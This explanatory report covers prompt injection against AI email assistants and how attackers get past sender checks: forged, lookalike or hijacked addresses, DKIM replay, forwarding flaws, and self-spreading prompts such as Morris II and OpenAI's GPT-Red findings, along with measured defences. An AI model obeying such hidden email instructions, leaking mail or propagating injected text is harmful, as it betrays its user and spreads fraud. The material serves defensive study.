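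Models may defer to a claimed authority. The researchers had a language model write attack emails, which succeeded in 14.38% of trials when it was given only the goal and in 22.50% when it was asked to write as an email administrator. That looks like some deference to an official tone, although the role may have improved the emails in other ways. A cleaner experiment would keep the body of each email the same and change only the sender shown to the model reading it. It could test whether that model follows instructions from "Colin" more often than from a stranger, and whether an authentication result changes that.

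Wu and colleagues found the 63 real applications by searching GitHub and Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models, and keeping those that worked with a test mailbox. They used a more lenient measure for these applications, sending attack emails aimed at stealing private mail until one succeeded. With Gmail and each of the six models, every application eventually failed, after 1.84 emails on average. With GPT-5.2 and ten email services, the average for compatible applications was 1.89.

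A 100% result with repeated attempts isn't comparable with the 73.54% from single trials, but it may be closer to what a determined attacker could achieve, since a stranger can send more than one email. About 90% of the applications also let the agent act without asking the user to confirm each operation. The sample came from public code sites, so the results are weaker evidence about large commercial products such as Copilot. Wu and colleagues reported the flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them, but the vendors hadn't fixed the flaws by publication.

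### Which defences helped

Wu and colleagues repeated the 480 trials with a range of defences. The table gives the success rate across all six models, and a lower rate means a better defence.

| Defence | What it does | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 73.54% |
| Spotlighting by datamarking | Marks the email text throughout as data | 72.92% |
| Delimiters | Mark where the email text begins and ends | 72.29% |
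| Warning or reminder | Warns the model about injected commands, or repeats the user's request after the email | 71.25–72.50% |
| Detection by a language model | Looks for signs of an attack in the email | 69.58–71.04% |
| Specific warning | Tells the model to distrust unsupported claims about the mailbox | 60.63% |
| AlignmentCheck | Reviews the agent's planned steps for signs that it has left the user's task | 37.50% |
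| Progent | Limits which tools the agent may use for a given task | 26.67% |
| EmailStateGuard | Checks the claim with the email provider, then checks whether the action fits the user's task | 0.00% |

Spotlighting prevented three of the 353 successful attacks. The model may have correctly identified the forged claim as coming from an email and still acted on it, because a statement's origin doesn't show whether it is true. Delimiters and spotlighting also mark all retrieved text the same way, whoever wrote it. The trials give good reason to doubt that a general "this is outside data" mark will stop this kind of attack, but they didn't test a mark that separates known contacts from strangers. They also didn't test StruQ or SecAlign, which Wu and colleagues left out because developers can't apply them uniformly to the commercial models in the study.

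Warning the model about the exact trick helped more than marking the text, but the attack still worked in three out of five trials. It succeeded far less often when the researchers controlled or reviewed the agent's actions. Progent still let through about a quarter of the attacks, because an action based on a false claim can be within the agent's permissions and appear relevant to the task.

EmailStateGuard, the researchers' own prototype, stopped every attack. Before the agent acts on a claim about the mailbox, the guard checks the claim with the email provider through a channel that the sender can't write to. It blocks the operation if the provider's answer contradicts the email. It also blocks the operation if the recipient or scope doesn't fit the user's request, even when the claim is true. Wu and colleagues designed this defence for their own attack, so its perfect score is little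 evidence of how well it would stop attacks based on other lies. For example, a provider can confirm whether Ruth's mailbox is full, but not whether Benbow has changed banks.

If a developer only adds a note to the context that a message comes from an unknown external sender, the model still decides what to do with the message, and the attacker can try to persuade it. The developer can instead have software enforce limits based on the sender. The attacker then has to get past that check by forging a trusted address, registering a lookalike domain or taking over a real account.

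The same external mark can serve either purpose. In the roadmap entry *Outlook* (2026), Microsoft announced a feature, rolling out in June, that would let users make the External tag a condition in their inbox rules. Ruth could use such a rule to move outside mail into a separate folder. If her assistant's developer also denied the assistant access to that folder, the tag would control what the assistant reads, even if neither Ruth nor the model paid attention to it.

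## How can an outsider pass as a trusted sender?

An outsider can get past a sender gate by forging a trusted address, using an address that resembles one, or exchanging a few emails to qualify as a contact. Whether these methods work depends on what the gate compares and whether the mail system's checks were correct. The studies below measured whether forged mail reached inboxes, passed authentication or showed a false sender. They didn't test AI assistants, but a gate relies on the same addresses and authentication results.

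### Familiar names and lookalike domains

The display name is the easiest thing to fake. A stranger can open a webmail account, call it "Colin" and write to Ruth. The message passes DMARC for the webmail provider's domain, because DMARC doesn't check display names. A gate admits the message if it looks up "Colin" in Ruth's contacts, but not if it looks up the full address.

Microsoft's *Phishing actors exploit complex routing and misconfigurations to spoof domains* (2026) describes a fraud that combined a false display name with a forged address. Companies' accounting departments received invoices that appeared to come from their own address, with the chief executive's real name displayed as the sender. The emails included an invented earlier exchange between the chief executive and the person asking for payment, and most also had a tax form and a fake bank letter attached. An assistant that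 summarised such an email would find its parts consistent.

An attacker who uses a lookalike domain doesn't need to forge anything, so no fix to DMARC would stop the trick. A stranger could register stairs-office.example, set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC correctly, and write as colin@stairs-office.example. The message would pass authentication, but an exact comparison with the gate's list would keep it out because the domain isn't listed. The trick works if the gate accepts any authenticated sender, or if Ruth misreads the address and saves it as a contact. It can also work if a language model decides which address looks right, as PRUDENTIA's planner did with the password reset emails.

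A badly written filter can also mistake an outsider for a trusted sender. *Email Prompt Injection Defense*, Geene's guide to the email company Nylas's command-line tool, advises developers to fetch only the sender, subject and date of each message, and to open the body only if the message passes a check. But the guide's sample filter accepts a message if an approved domain name appears anywhere in the sender's address. If partner.org is approved, an address at partner.org.example passes too, though someone else may own that domain. The filter also ignores authentication results, so it would admit mail from a forged it-admin address at the recipient's own company domain, which the guide gives as an example of an attack.

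Geene acknowledges that subject lines can also carry injected instructions, so the gate has to check senders before the model reads even a list of subjects.

### Forged internal mail that arrives anyway

If a stranger forges an address at Ruth's own company, the message will normally fail DMARC, and large mail services usually act on the failure. *Weak Links in Authentication Chains* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that 23 of 30 email services rejected messages that failed SPF and DMARC, and the other seven marked them as spam. But a company can set up its mail in a way that lets forgeries through.

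One route is Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature for printers, scanners and older software that can't log in to a mail account. It lets them send messages to the company's staff through a Microsoft server without a password. The server's address follows a predictable pattern, so outsiders can work it out and use it too.

Varonis' *Ongoing Campaign Abuses Microsoft 365’s Direct Send to Deliver Phishing Emails* (2025) describes a campaign that began in May 2025 and targeted more than 70 organisations, mostly in the United States. Employees received fake voicemail notices that appeared to come from their own addresses. An attached PDF contained a QR code that led to a fake Microsoft login page. One message, whose header Varonis published, failed SPF and DMARC and had no DKIM signature, but Microsoft's server still delivered it. Finland's national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI (2025), issued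 a bulletin about Direct Send that July.

Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, also saw attackers using Direct Send. It says Direct Send prevents SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks, and that its example messages would have been rejected if the checks had run. Varonis's header shows that in at least one case the checks did run and the server delivered the message despite the failures. A gate that requires a DMARC pass would have stopped the message in either case, since neither a failed check nor a skipped one produces a pass.

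Microsoft disputes that Direct Send is to blame for all such mail. It attributes the forged internal messages it observed to a different setup, in which a company's incoming mail passes through another system, such as an outside spam filter, before reaching Microsoft 365. If the company has configured that connection badly, Microsoft can't detect forgeries correctly. Microsoft says companies whose mail goes straight to Microsoft 365 aren't exposed to this problem. Varonis doesn't report how the victims routed their mail, so Microsoft and Varonis may be describing different weaknesses or partly the same one.

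In Microsoft's examples, its servers treated forged messages differently. One message failed DMARC and the server took no action. Another failed and went to the spam folder, although the recorded action was a form of reject. The fake invoice had a DMARC result of "none" and reached the inbox, so a gate that blocked only messages marked "fail" would have admitted it.

In April 2025 Microsoft introduced a setting called Reject Direct Send. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Introduces Control for Direct Send in Exchange Online* (2025) explains that when the setting is on, the server refuses Direct Send messages with an error, though nobody may notice if a printer's mail stops arriving. The setting was initially off by default, and Microsoft planned to turn it on for new customers. Cisco Talos warns that turning off Direct Send without preparation can interrupt invoice processing and building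 notifications.

Rapid7's *Microsoft 365 Direct Send Abuse*, last updated in July 2026, describes a significant rise in the number of attackers using Direct Send. Microsoft was still helping administrators prepare to block it that year. Its *Change Optics report for Exchange Online begins public preview* tells them to use a new report to assess their Direct Send traffic before they turn on the block.

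### Message D under two versions of an internal-domain rule

Suppose Ruth's mail system delivers message D, the forgery from "Colin", even though it fails DMARC. The table shows what happens if her assistant's gate only compares the sender's domain with the company's registered domains, and what happens if it also requires a DMARC pass.

| Message | Domain comparison only | Domain comparison and DMARC pass |
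|---|---|---|
| A: Colin's real report, DMARC "pass" | Admitted | Admitted |
| D: forged message from "Colin", DMARC "fail" | Admitted | Withheld |
| A scan that the office printer sends through Direct Send, with no pass | Admitted | Withheld |

Under the simpler rule, the assistant treats the stranger's hidden text as internal mail and may collect the price lists and forward them. The DMARC requirement keeps message D from the assistant, but it also withholds genuine scans until an administrator gives the printer a way to authenticate.

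Office 365 IT Pros reports that Microsoft's external-email control for Copilot checks the sender's domain in the message's metadata, but metadata can be misleading too. The forged messages that Microsoft analysed had a header field named InternalOrgSender set to "True", even though other fields showed that the message came from outside and that the sender was anonymous. A developer who relied on InternalOrgSender alone would treat message D as internal. Microsoft hasn't said which fields Copilot's control uses.

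A DMARC requirement also needs careful setup at a company that uses an outside spam filter. All incoming mail may reach Microsoft's server from the filter, so a genuine invoice from Benbow can fail DMARC for the same reasons as forwarded mail. The administrator has to configure the connection so that Microsoft can identify the original server, or have the gate use the result from the system that first received the message.

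### Software that reads one message two ways

Even when a message passes DMARC, a gate can accept the wrong sender if two programs differ on which address the pass covers. To find such mismatches for *Composition Kills*, Chen, Paxson and Jiang (2020) studied the email standards and several open-source mail programs, then wrote messages that software could interpret in more than one way. They tested 10 email providers and 19 mail clients, 10 of them web interfaces. They found 18 types of exploit, and every provider and client was vulnerable to some of them.

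At six of the ten providers, the disagreement was between programs inside the receiving server. In one type of attack, the envelope sender uses a made-up subdomain of a trusted domain. Some SPF software finds no list of permitted servers for the subdomain, so it checks the name that the connecting server gave for itself. The attacker controls that name, so SPF passes. Some DMARC software then treats this as a pass for the envelope sender, whose domain aligns with the forged From address. The server therefore records a DMARC pass for a domain that the attacker doesn't control.

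A gate can't detect this error because the header is genuine and comes from the right server, but contains the wrong result. Only the mail provider can fix the error.

All ten providers were vulnerable to a second kind of disagreement, between the server that checks a message and the program that displays it. If a message has two From addresses, the server might check the attacker's address while the mail program shows Colin's. An inbox assistant's code, which takes the place of the mail program, might read Colin's address, find a DMARC pass, and wrongly treat the pass as applying to Colin. A gate that accepts only messages with a single From address matching the DMARC result avoids this mistake.

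Shen and colleagues ran a larger study of 30 services and 23 mail clients. They identified 14 attacks, nine of them new, and found that every service and client was vulnerable to at least one. They tried each attack three times and counted it only if it worked all three times. The table gives some of their results.

| Ambiguity in the message | Result across 30 services |
|---|---|
| More than one From header | 19 affected |
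| Several addresses in one From header | 15 accepted the message |
| Characters that make software stop reading an address too early | 13 showed a misleading address |
| An encoded address that the server checks without decoding | 7 affected |
| A made-up subdomain of a real domain | 13 affected |

The researchers tested how addresses were displayed by putting messages directly into the inbox, so those tests don't show that the messages would have got past a spam filter. Eleven vendors responded positively to the researchers' reports, but the study doesn't establish which flaws remain in 2026. Shen and colleagues also found that services had fixed most of the flaws from an earlier study within two years, so the older counts probably overstate how many of these attacks still work. But a new assistant may have new code for reading addresses, and its developer could repeat mistakes that the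 large mail services have already corrected.

SMTP smuggling, which Timo Longin of the security firm SEC Consult published in December 2023, exploits differences in how mail servers detect the end of a message. SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to send messages to each other, marks the end with a fixed sequence of characters, but some servers also accepted a slightly different sequence. An attacker could write an email that the sending provider treated as one message and the receiving server split into two, and could choose any sender for the second message.

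The hidden message came from the provider's real server, so it could pass SPF for other domains that used the same provider. If the forged From address matched one of those domains, it could also pass DMARC. Microsoft and the German provider GMX fixed their outgoing servers, and the makers of widely used mail server software released changes. A company that runs a server without those changes may still be exposed, and forged messages would reach its gate with an apparently valid pass.

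### Replaying a signed message

A DKIM signature can survive forwarding, so anyone who has a signed message can send it again from another server, and the copy can still pass DMARC. Chen and colleagues point out that attackers can find signed messages in advertising, registration emails and public mailing lists.

An exact copy is of limited use because the attacker can't choose its content. But Chen and colleagues found ways to add deceptive content without breaking the signature, and all ten providers were vulnerable to at least one. DKIM lets the signer cover only the first part of the body, up to a stated length. If Benbow signed its newsletter that way, a stranger could add hidden instructions after the signed part and send the altered newsletter to Ruth. It would pass the gate because it would still have Benbow's real address and a DMARC pass, and the assistant would read the added text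 along with the rest.

A receiving system can protect itself by ignoring DKIM signatures that cover only part of a message's body. A gate that reads only "dkim=pass" in the results can't distinguish these from signatures that cover the whole body.

Attackers can also get a trusted domain to sign text they wrote. In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson described a phishing email about a supposed subpoena that came from a Google address and had a valid Google signature. The attackers had registered an app with Google and put their phishing text in the app's name. Google's system then sent a security alert containing that name to an account the attackers controlled, and they passed the signed alert on to their targets. Google said it was introducing protections against this method.

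Other services have the same problem if their automatic emails include text from customers, such as the title of a shared document or a note with an invitation. If Ruth puts a document-sharing service on her allowlist, the gate admits text from anyone who can make that service email her. The attacker doesn't have to replay a message. DKIM2 would make replay harder by signing the intended destination, but it wouldn't stop a service from sending a stranger's words directly to Ruth.

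### Forwarders and shared servers

One provider's servers may send mail for thousands of companies, and each company's SPF list permits those servers. If Benbow is one of these companies, it relies on the provider to stop other customers from sending mail with Benbow's address.

In *Forward Pass*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2023) showed that automatic forwarding could defeat this protection. They opened accounts at 16 email providers, set up four mailing-list services, and sent genuine and forged messages through different combinations of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the forged message reached the inbox without a warning.

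In one attack, an outsider opens a personal account with the email provider that the trusted domain uses, and sets it to accept a forged message and forward it to the victim. The attacker then sends that account a message from outside, with a forged From address at the trusted domain. Some providers changed the envelope sender to match the forged address when they forwarded the message. Because the forwarded message came from a server on the trusted domain's SPF list, it passed the victim's server's SPF and DMARC checks.

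Outsiders could send forged messages through six email providers, including Outlook and iCloud. This exposed more than 12% of the 100,000 most popular domains and 32% of US government (.gov) domains to impersonation. A DMARC policy of reject didn't protect those domains, because the forged messages passed the final check.

Liu and colleagues also demonstrated three other attacks. The table shows how each of the four would affect a gate that requires a DMARC pass, and how the providers had responded by the time the study was published.

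| Route of the forged message | DMARC result on arrival | Does requiring a pass stop it? | Response by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded by a provider on the trusted domain's SPF list | Pass | No | Hushmail fixed it, Microsoft and iCloud partly fixed it, and Runbox didn't consider it a flaw |
| Forwarded by a large provider whose mail Gmail and Outlook checked less strictly | Fail, but delivered | Yes | Gmail fixed it and Microsoft made partial fixes |
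| Forwarded with an ARC record that Zoho misread | Zoho treated it as a pass | Probably not | Zoho fixed it |
| Sent through a mailing list at the trusted domain | Pass | No | Gaggle said it would start enforcing DMARC |

The mailing-list attack could affect Ruth directly. Suppose her company has a staff list at stairs.example and a DMARC policy of "none". A stranger sends a message to the list using Colin's address. The message fails DMARC, but the list software accepts it because the policy doesn't require blocking messages that fail. The software then sends it to everyone on the list with an envelope sender at stairs.example, which matches the domain in Colin's address, so Ruth's copy passes DMARC. About 10% of .edu domains and 5% of .gov domains were potentially open to this attack. A stricter policy would protect the company if its list software enforced it.

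Some domains' SPF lists include network addresses that outsiders can use through cloud servers, proxies and other shared services, which lets an attacker send mail as those domains. *BREAKSPF* (Wang, Kuranaga and colleagues, 2024) compared 87,430 such addresses with the SPF lists of the million most popular domains and found 23,916 vulnerable domains, or about 2.4%, including 23 of the top 1,000. One of the addresses would let an attacker send mail as more than 10,000 domains.

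Wang and colleagues confirmed with a few test messages that such forgeries could pass SPF and DMARC and reach inboxes at popular services, though they didn't test every vulnerable domain. Tencent and Shopee fixed their SPF lists after the researchers reported the problem. Every other owner has to correct its own list, and a gate's developer can't do that for them.

A developer could instead require an aligned DKIM signature, not just an SPF pass, before the assistant does anything risky. This would stop the BreakSPF attack and forwarded forgeries that pass only SPF. It would also exclude legitimate mail from suppliers that don't sign their messages. Some forgeries would still get through. Liu and colleagues found that iCloud, Hushmail and Runbox added valid signatures to some forged mail they forwarded, if the forged sender address was at a domain they hosted. Shen and colleagues had earlier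 found a similar fault at Yahoo, Office 365 and Alibaba Cloud.

### Becoming a known contact

An attacker can also use their own address and get Ruth to reply. If her gate accepts email from everyone she has written to, the attacker might pose as an architect and ask for the price of four staircases, with no hidden text in the first email. Ruth replies because answering such enquiries is part of her job. The attacker's second email contains instructions for her assistant. The gate accepts it because it comes from a known contact's real address and passes DMARC.

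The first email looks just like the honest enquiry in message C, and email authentication can't distinguish them. Because Ruth answers every plausible enquiry, the rule protects her less than it protects someone who rarely writes to strangers.

The attack is easier if the assistant sends replies itself. If the gate counts every address in the sent-mail folder as a known contact, the assistant's acknowledgement makes the stranger a trusted sender before Ruth has seen the enquiry. An automatic out-of-office reply could do the same if the mail system saves it in that folder.

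To prevent this, the gate should count only replies that Ruth wrote or approved, so the mail system has to record which messages the assistant sent by itself. The assistant also shouldn't be able to add contacts or allowlist entries without her approval. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacked the assistant once could make it save their address, and the gate would keep admitting their mail even after Ruth deleted the first hostile message.

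Geene gives an invented example of an attacker who builds trust over three days. In the first email, the attacker supplies a harmless template for weekly reports. In the second, he asks the agent to copy the reports to another address, supposedly set up by the IT department. In the third, he "corrects" that address to one he controls and asks the agent to resend last week's report. He never tells the agent to ignore its instructions. A known-contact gate would stop the first email, but if someone found it in the inbox and replied with thanks, the gate would admit the next two.

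A developer can limit the damage by giving a new contact less authority than an established one. After Ruth replies to an enquiry, the assistant could read and summarise the sender's later messages, but it would still need her approval before using those messages to decide where to send a file or whom to pay.

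## What if the hostile text comes from a trusted account?

Message E, which gives Ruth new bank details for Benbow Timber, comes from Benbow's real mailbox. An attacker has stolen the password, perhaps with a fake login page, and writes from the address that normally sends her invoices. Benbow's server handles the message like any other, so it passes DMARC, correctly, because Benbow's domain did authorise it.

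When a phishing email passes SPF or DKIM, that can be a sign that an attacker controls the sender's account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) counted a phishing email as coming from a hijacked account if, for example, it had passed either check or a copy was in the employee's sent mail.

The table follows message E through the rules described so far.

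| Rule | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DMARC pass required | Benbow's domain authorised the message | Admitted |
| Internal domain | Benbow is outside the company | Excluded, along with Benbow's honest invoices |
| Known contact | Ruth has written to this address for years | Admitted |
| Allowlist | Benbow is on the list | Admitted |
| Separate allowlist for each task | Benbow may update deliveries but not start payments | Can't start a payment, but can change the delivery schedule |
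| Integrity label based on the sender | Trusted | The assistant may act on the message |
| External mark | The same mark as on every Benbow email | No warning |
| Bank details compared with supplier records | The account numbers differ | The assistant doesn't prepare the payment |

The internal-domain rule stops message E only because it stops everything from Benbow. If the attacker had taken over Colin's account instead, the rule would have let the message through. Comparing the bank details works whoever the sender is, because it checks the account number rather than the sender's address.

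However, the hidden text in message E instructs the assistant to list the new bank details as an urgent task rather than make a payment, and listing a task needs no special permission. Updating Benbow's account may then appear in Ruth's morning summary as a task for today, and she might question it less there than in an email.

### Lateral phishing

Lateral phishing is phishing from a hijacked account at an organisation. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Barracuda, studied 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were Barracuda customers that used Microsoft's Office 365. The researchers combined attacks that people had reported with others that their own software detected.

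The researchers identified 154 hijacked accounts at 33 organisations, which had sent 1,902 distinct phishing emails. The proportion affected, 33 of 92 organisations, overstates how common the problem was, because the researchers chose 23 of the organisations for having already reported such attacks. They picked the other 69 at random, and 10 of those, or 14%, had at least one incident in the seven months. The true share could be higher, since the study would have missed unreported attacks on a few people.

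Attackers used the hijacked accounts to email 101,276 people, about 41% of whom worked at the same organisation as the account's owner. An internal-domain rule would have let the messages to those colleagues through. In 44 cases, the attacker wrote to at least a third of the people the owner had emailed in the previous month. Many of those recipients would have had the owner as a known contact.

Although the attackers could read the mailbox, only 7% of incidents had content tailored to the recipient or organisation. Most relied on a supposed shared document or a warning about the recipient's account. But almost a third of the attackers did some work by hand, such as answering people who asked whether the email was genuine or deleting the evidence from the owner's mailbox.

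At least 11% of the attackers took over another account, but the typical rate was only one new account for every 542 colleagues contacted. Wu and colleagues needed about two emails on average to hijack each email application they tested. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that an attacker with a trusted account may find assistants easier to fool than employees.

### What the fraud figures count

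The FBI calls frauds like the one in message E business email compromise. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 such complaints for 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. Only investment fraud cost victims more. Nacha, which oversees the network US banks use for electronic transfers, gives 21,442 complaints and losses of close to $2.8 billion for 2024 in *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025).

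These figures count fraud against people, not attacks on AI assistants, and the totals don't separate hijacked mailboxes from forged or lookalike addresses. The FBI also marks 22,364 complaints from 2025 as related to AI, but it uses that category for crimes in which AI was a tool. The figures do show that criminals already make a great deal of money from messages that appear to come from a trusted business contact. An assistant that repeats such a message to its user, or acts on it, could help them.

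### Honest senders who pass on other people's words

A trusted sender can also deliver hostile text without knowing it. A sender gate checks who sent the message, but that person may not have written everything in it.

Ruth's company website probably has a contact form. When a visitor fills it in, the site emails the entry to Ruth from an address such as forms@stairs.example. The message comes from an internal domain and passes DMARC, but a stranger wrote the enquiry. A comment on a shared document can reach her the same way, in a notification from a service she trusts. A mailing list may combine posts by 20 people in a daily digest sent from the list's own address.

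Attachments are another route. Måløy (2026) published an attack on Copilot for Word in *Context Collapse, Part 3*, after a 144-day disclosure process with Microsoft. As iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* explains, the attack hides instructions in a document as tiny white text on a white background. Copilot removes the formatting before it reads the document, so the model sees text that a person would miss. If an employee uses the document as a source for a new one, the instructions make Copilot halve the financial figures and copy the hidden text into the new file.

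The employee's own report now carries the hostile text. If Colin wrote it and emailed it to Ruth, the email would come from a real colleague at a real company address and pass the gate's DMARC check. The text keeps spreading even if someone deletes the first document. Måløy got past a Microsoft fix in April by rewording the instructions, and got past a change of model in July within a day. According to *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026), Microsoft still had no working fix when Måløy published.

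False information can spread without any hidden instructions. In *ConfusedPilot* (2024), an attacker inside a company plants a fake sales report. Copilot uses it to answer an honest employee's question, and the employee puts the answer in a new document and shares it. The attacker can then delete the original report. Labeling the fake report as untrusted would help only if the label stayed with the text when the employee copied it into the new document.

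### A forwarded thread with several authors

Suppose Colin forwards Ruth a conversation about the architect's four staircases. He writes "Please price this by Friday" at the top, above a reply from Benbow about oak prices, followed by the architect's original enquiry with a PDF specification attached. The architect copied the enquiry from a template that contains hidden instructions.

| Part of the message | Apparent author | Evidence | Suitable label |
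|---|---|---|---|
| Note at the top | Colin | DMARC pass and the company's control over its accounts | Trusted |
| Quoted reply about oak | Benbow | A name and address in the forwarded text | Untrusted, unless software finds the original in a mailbox |
| Quoted enquiry | Architect | A name and address in the forwarded text | Untrusted |
| PDF specification | Unknown | None | Untrusted |

The DKIM signature on Colin's message also covers the quoted text, but it proves only that the company's server sent those words. The "From" lines inside the quoted thread are ordinary text that Colin or anyone earlier in the chain could have changed.

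If the gate gives the whole message one label based on Colin's address, the hidden instructions reach the assistant as trusted internal mail. If it marks the whole message as untrusted because one part is untrusted, the assistant can't act on Colin's simple request without asking Ruth. If it labels each part separately, the assistant can take the task and the deadline from Colin's note and leave the rest to a quarantined model with no tools.

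The same difficulty could weaken Microsoft's 2026 fix for another flaw Måløy found. Hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot in Outlook change meeting times in a daily summary or put internal material in replies to an attacker. According to iTnews, the fix works only if the organisation has switched on the external-sender flag. Outlook bases this flag on the sender's domain, so an enquiry Colin forwards would probably arrive without it.

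### Prompts that spread between assistants

An assistant that writes email can also pass hostile text to its owner's contacts. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) included an early mock-up of this. In it, a user asked an assistant to check for new mail, and a planted email told the assistant to send the same instructions to every contact. The assistant prepared messages to three people.

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the idea in *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024). They named their attack Morris II after the Morris worm, a program that spread across the internet in 1988 by copying itself from one computer to another. Morris II is text that makes a language model copy it into the next email, along with private information from the user's mailbox.

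It spreads as follows:

1. The attacker emails the text to a first user, whose assistant stores it with the rest of the user's mail.
2. A second person writes to the first user about something else.
3. The assistant searches the stored mail for anything relevant to a reply, and retrieves the attacker's email.
4. The model follows the hidden instructions and writes a reply containing the same text and some of the first user's private data.
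5. The reply goes to the second person, whose assistant stores it and can pass it on in turn.

The second person started the exchange, so the first user is already one of their known contacts. The infected reply comes from the first user's real account, passes DMARC and answers a question the second person asked, so a known-contact gate will let it through. If Ruth's gate keeps out strangers but Benbow's assistant has no gate, a stranger can send the text to Benbow, and it can then reach Ruth from Benbow's account.

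The researchers first tested this with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro on 50 emails from one author's mailbox. How often the hostile text spread depended on how many stored emails the assistant retrieved for each reply. With 5 to 15, Gemini always copied the text whenever it was retrieved, but the search rarely found it, so it would reach a new user about once in every 10 to 20 emails received. With 20 to 30, it would spread once in every two to five emails received. With more than 30, the search usually found the text, but Gemini often failed to copy it.

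In a revised version, Cohen and colleagues used a public collection of emails from the energy company Enron and found that the attack compromised a new assistant about once in every five emails the model wrote. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of such attacks, reports that after the text had been passed on 20 times, it still worked almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its success rate with Gemini 1.5 Pro had fallen to 64%. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2025), a summary of the later conference version, Cohen reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

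The researchers did all of this in a laboratory, on an email program they had built. Some versions worked only if the user sent a draft the assistant had written, so a careful user could have stopped the copy. The stolen information went to other people in the chain, not back to the attacker, which makes the attack more useful for causing embarrassment than for spying.

### Later tests and incidents

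*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) found that the email attack still worked with Falcon3, a model released nine months after the original experiment. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) showed that an email could make Google's Gemini assistant leak the subjects of other messages through a web browser. It also described how that attack could become a worm by collecting the victim's contacts and writing to them.

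OpenAI reported a more recent example in September 2026. It has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. OpenAI says GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. According to *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, OpenAI found what it calls self-replicating prompt injections in June, while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

In the simplest example, a user asks an AI assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange the next session. Hidden text in the email says that replies should be in Spanish and quote the whole message, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The AI assistant does both, so its reply contains the hidden text. The target in this test was a model based on GPT-5.4-mini, but OpenAI also got GPT-5.5 to pass on an injection through the workplace chat service Slack.

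Many mail programs automatically quote the previous email in a reply, so hostile text can sometimes spread even when no model is involved. Because quoting is normal, an instruction to quote everything also looks much less suspicious than the role-play that Morris II used.

*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI expects its future models to resist these attacks better because their training will include them. The August review also found no uncontrolled worm on public email systems. So while hijacked accounts are a common crime, self-spreading email prompts have only been shown to be possible.

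Whether such a prompt would spread widely depends partly on how groups of assistants are connected. The August review gives a calculation for two groups. Let *a* be the average number of new infections that one infected assistant causes in its own group, and *b* the number it causes in the other group. Let *d* and *c* be the same two numbers for an assistant in the second group. If *a* and *d* are both below 1, an infection confined to either group would die out. With both groups connected, it can still keep growing if

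```
b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)
```

In the review's invented example, *a* is 0.75, *b* is 0.40, *c* is 0.55 and *d* is 0.45. The left side is 0.22 and the right side is about 0.14, so the infection grows. Ruth's company and its suppliers could form such a pair, because their staff write to each other every day. If the infected messages all travel between known contacts, a gate that blocks only strangers wouldn't lower any of the four numbers.

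### Looking for unusual messages

Mail systems can look for behaviour that doesn't fit an account's history. Ho and colleagues built a detector that found 87.3% of the known incidents in its test data. It raised a little over 300 false alarms in 87.4 million emails, but real attacks are so rare that fewer than one alert in four was correct.

That detector would probably miss message E. It relied mainly on links to rarely visited websites and unusually large numbers of recipients, but message E has no link and goes to one person. Time of day wouldn't help much either, since more than 80% of the attacks in the study happened during the account owner's normal working hours. The detector also used the sending organisation's outgoing mail, which Benbow's provider can see but Ruth's can't.

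Cohen and colleagues built a filter called Virtual Donkey to detect self-spreading prompts by looking for text that a model has copied from its input to its output. It caught every attack in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. If Ruth's assistant wrote 50 replies a day, that would mean about four false alarms a week. The filter would be less reliable on OpenAI's example, because harmless replies also quote earlier messages. It would also miss text that the mail program adds after the model has finished, unless the developer ran it on the complete outgoing email.

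### Confirming by another channel

Ruth can check the new bank details by calling Benbow on a number from her own records. This works even if the attacker controls every email account at Benbow. Replying to message E to ask whether it is genuine does not work, because the attacker would receive the question, and Ho and colleagues found attackers who answered such questions. Calling a phone number given in the email is no safer, because the attacker could have put it there.

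Checking by phone takes time, so it suits rare decisions where a mistake would be expensive. A supplier may change banks once in several years, and a five-minute call is a small burden compared with the average loss in the FBI's figures. But Ruth can't phone everyone whose email her assistant summarises. The assistant also shouldn't be able to mark the check as complete based on another email.

### Labelling quoted text separately

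Separate labels would keep the architect's words from gaining Colin's authority, but only if the software can tell where each person's text begins. Mail programs mark quotations in different ways, and if Colin pasted in someone else's paragraph without marking it, the software would treat it as his.

An attacker who controls Benbow's account could also abuse the labels by writing a false passage and formatting it as an earlier message from Ruth. Software should therefore not trust quoted text more than it trusts the sender of the email containing it, unless it finds the original message in Ruth's own mailbox and can use the authentication result recorded when that message arrived.

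Even perfect labels wouldn't help with message E, because the attacker wrote it as new text from Benbow's own address.

### Limits that apply to trusted senders too

A developer can require the same checks on a consequential action no matter who requests it. Ruth's assistant might have to get her approval before sending a file to a new address, and refuse to pay any account that isn't in the supplier records. These limits stop an attacker using Benbow's mailbox as well as they stop a stranger.

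*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that an assistant's access to data should depend on who is in the conversation. When Ruth's assistant drafts a reply to Benbow, for example, it could search only material Benbow may already see. Hidden text in Benbow's email might still influence the reply, but the company's price lists wouldn't be in the context to leak. The same limit would have prevented Morris II from adding one person's private emails to a reply to someone else.

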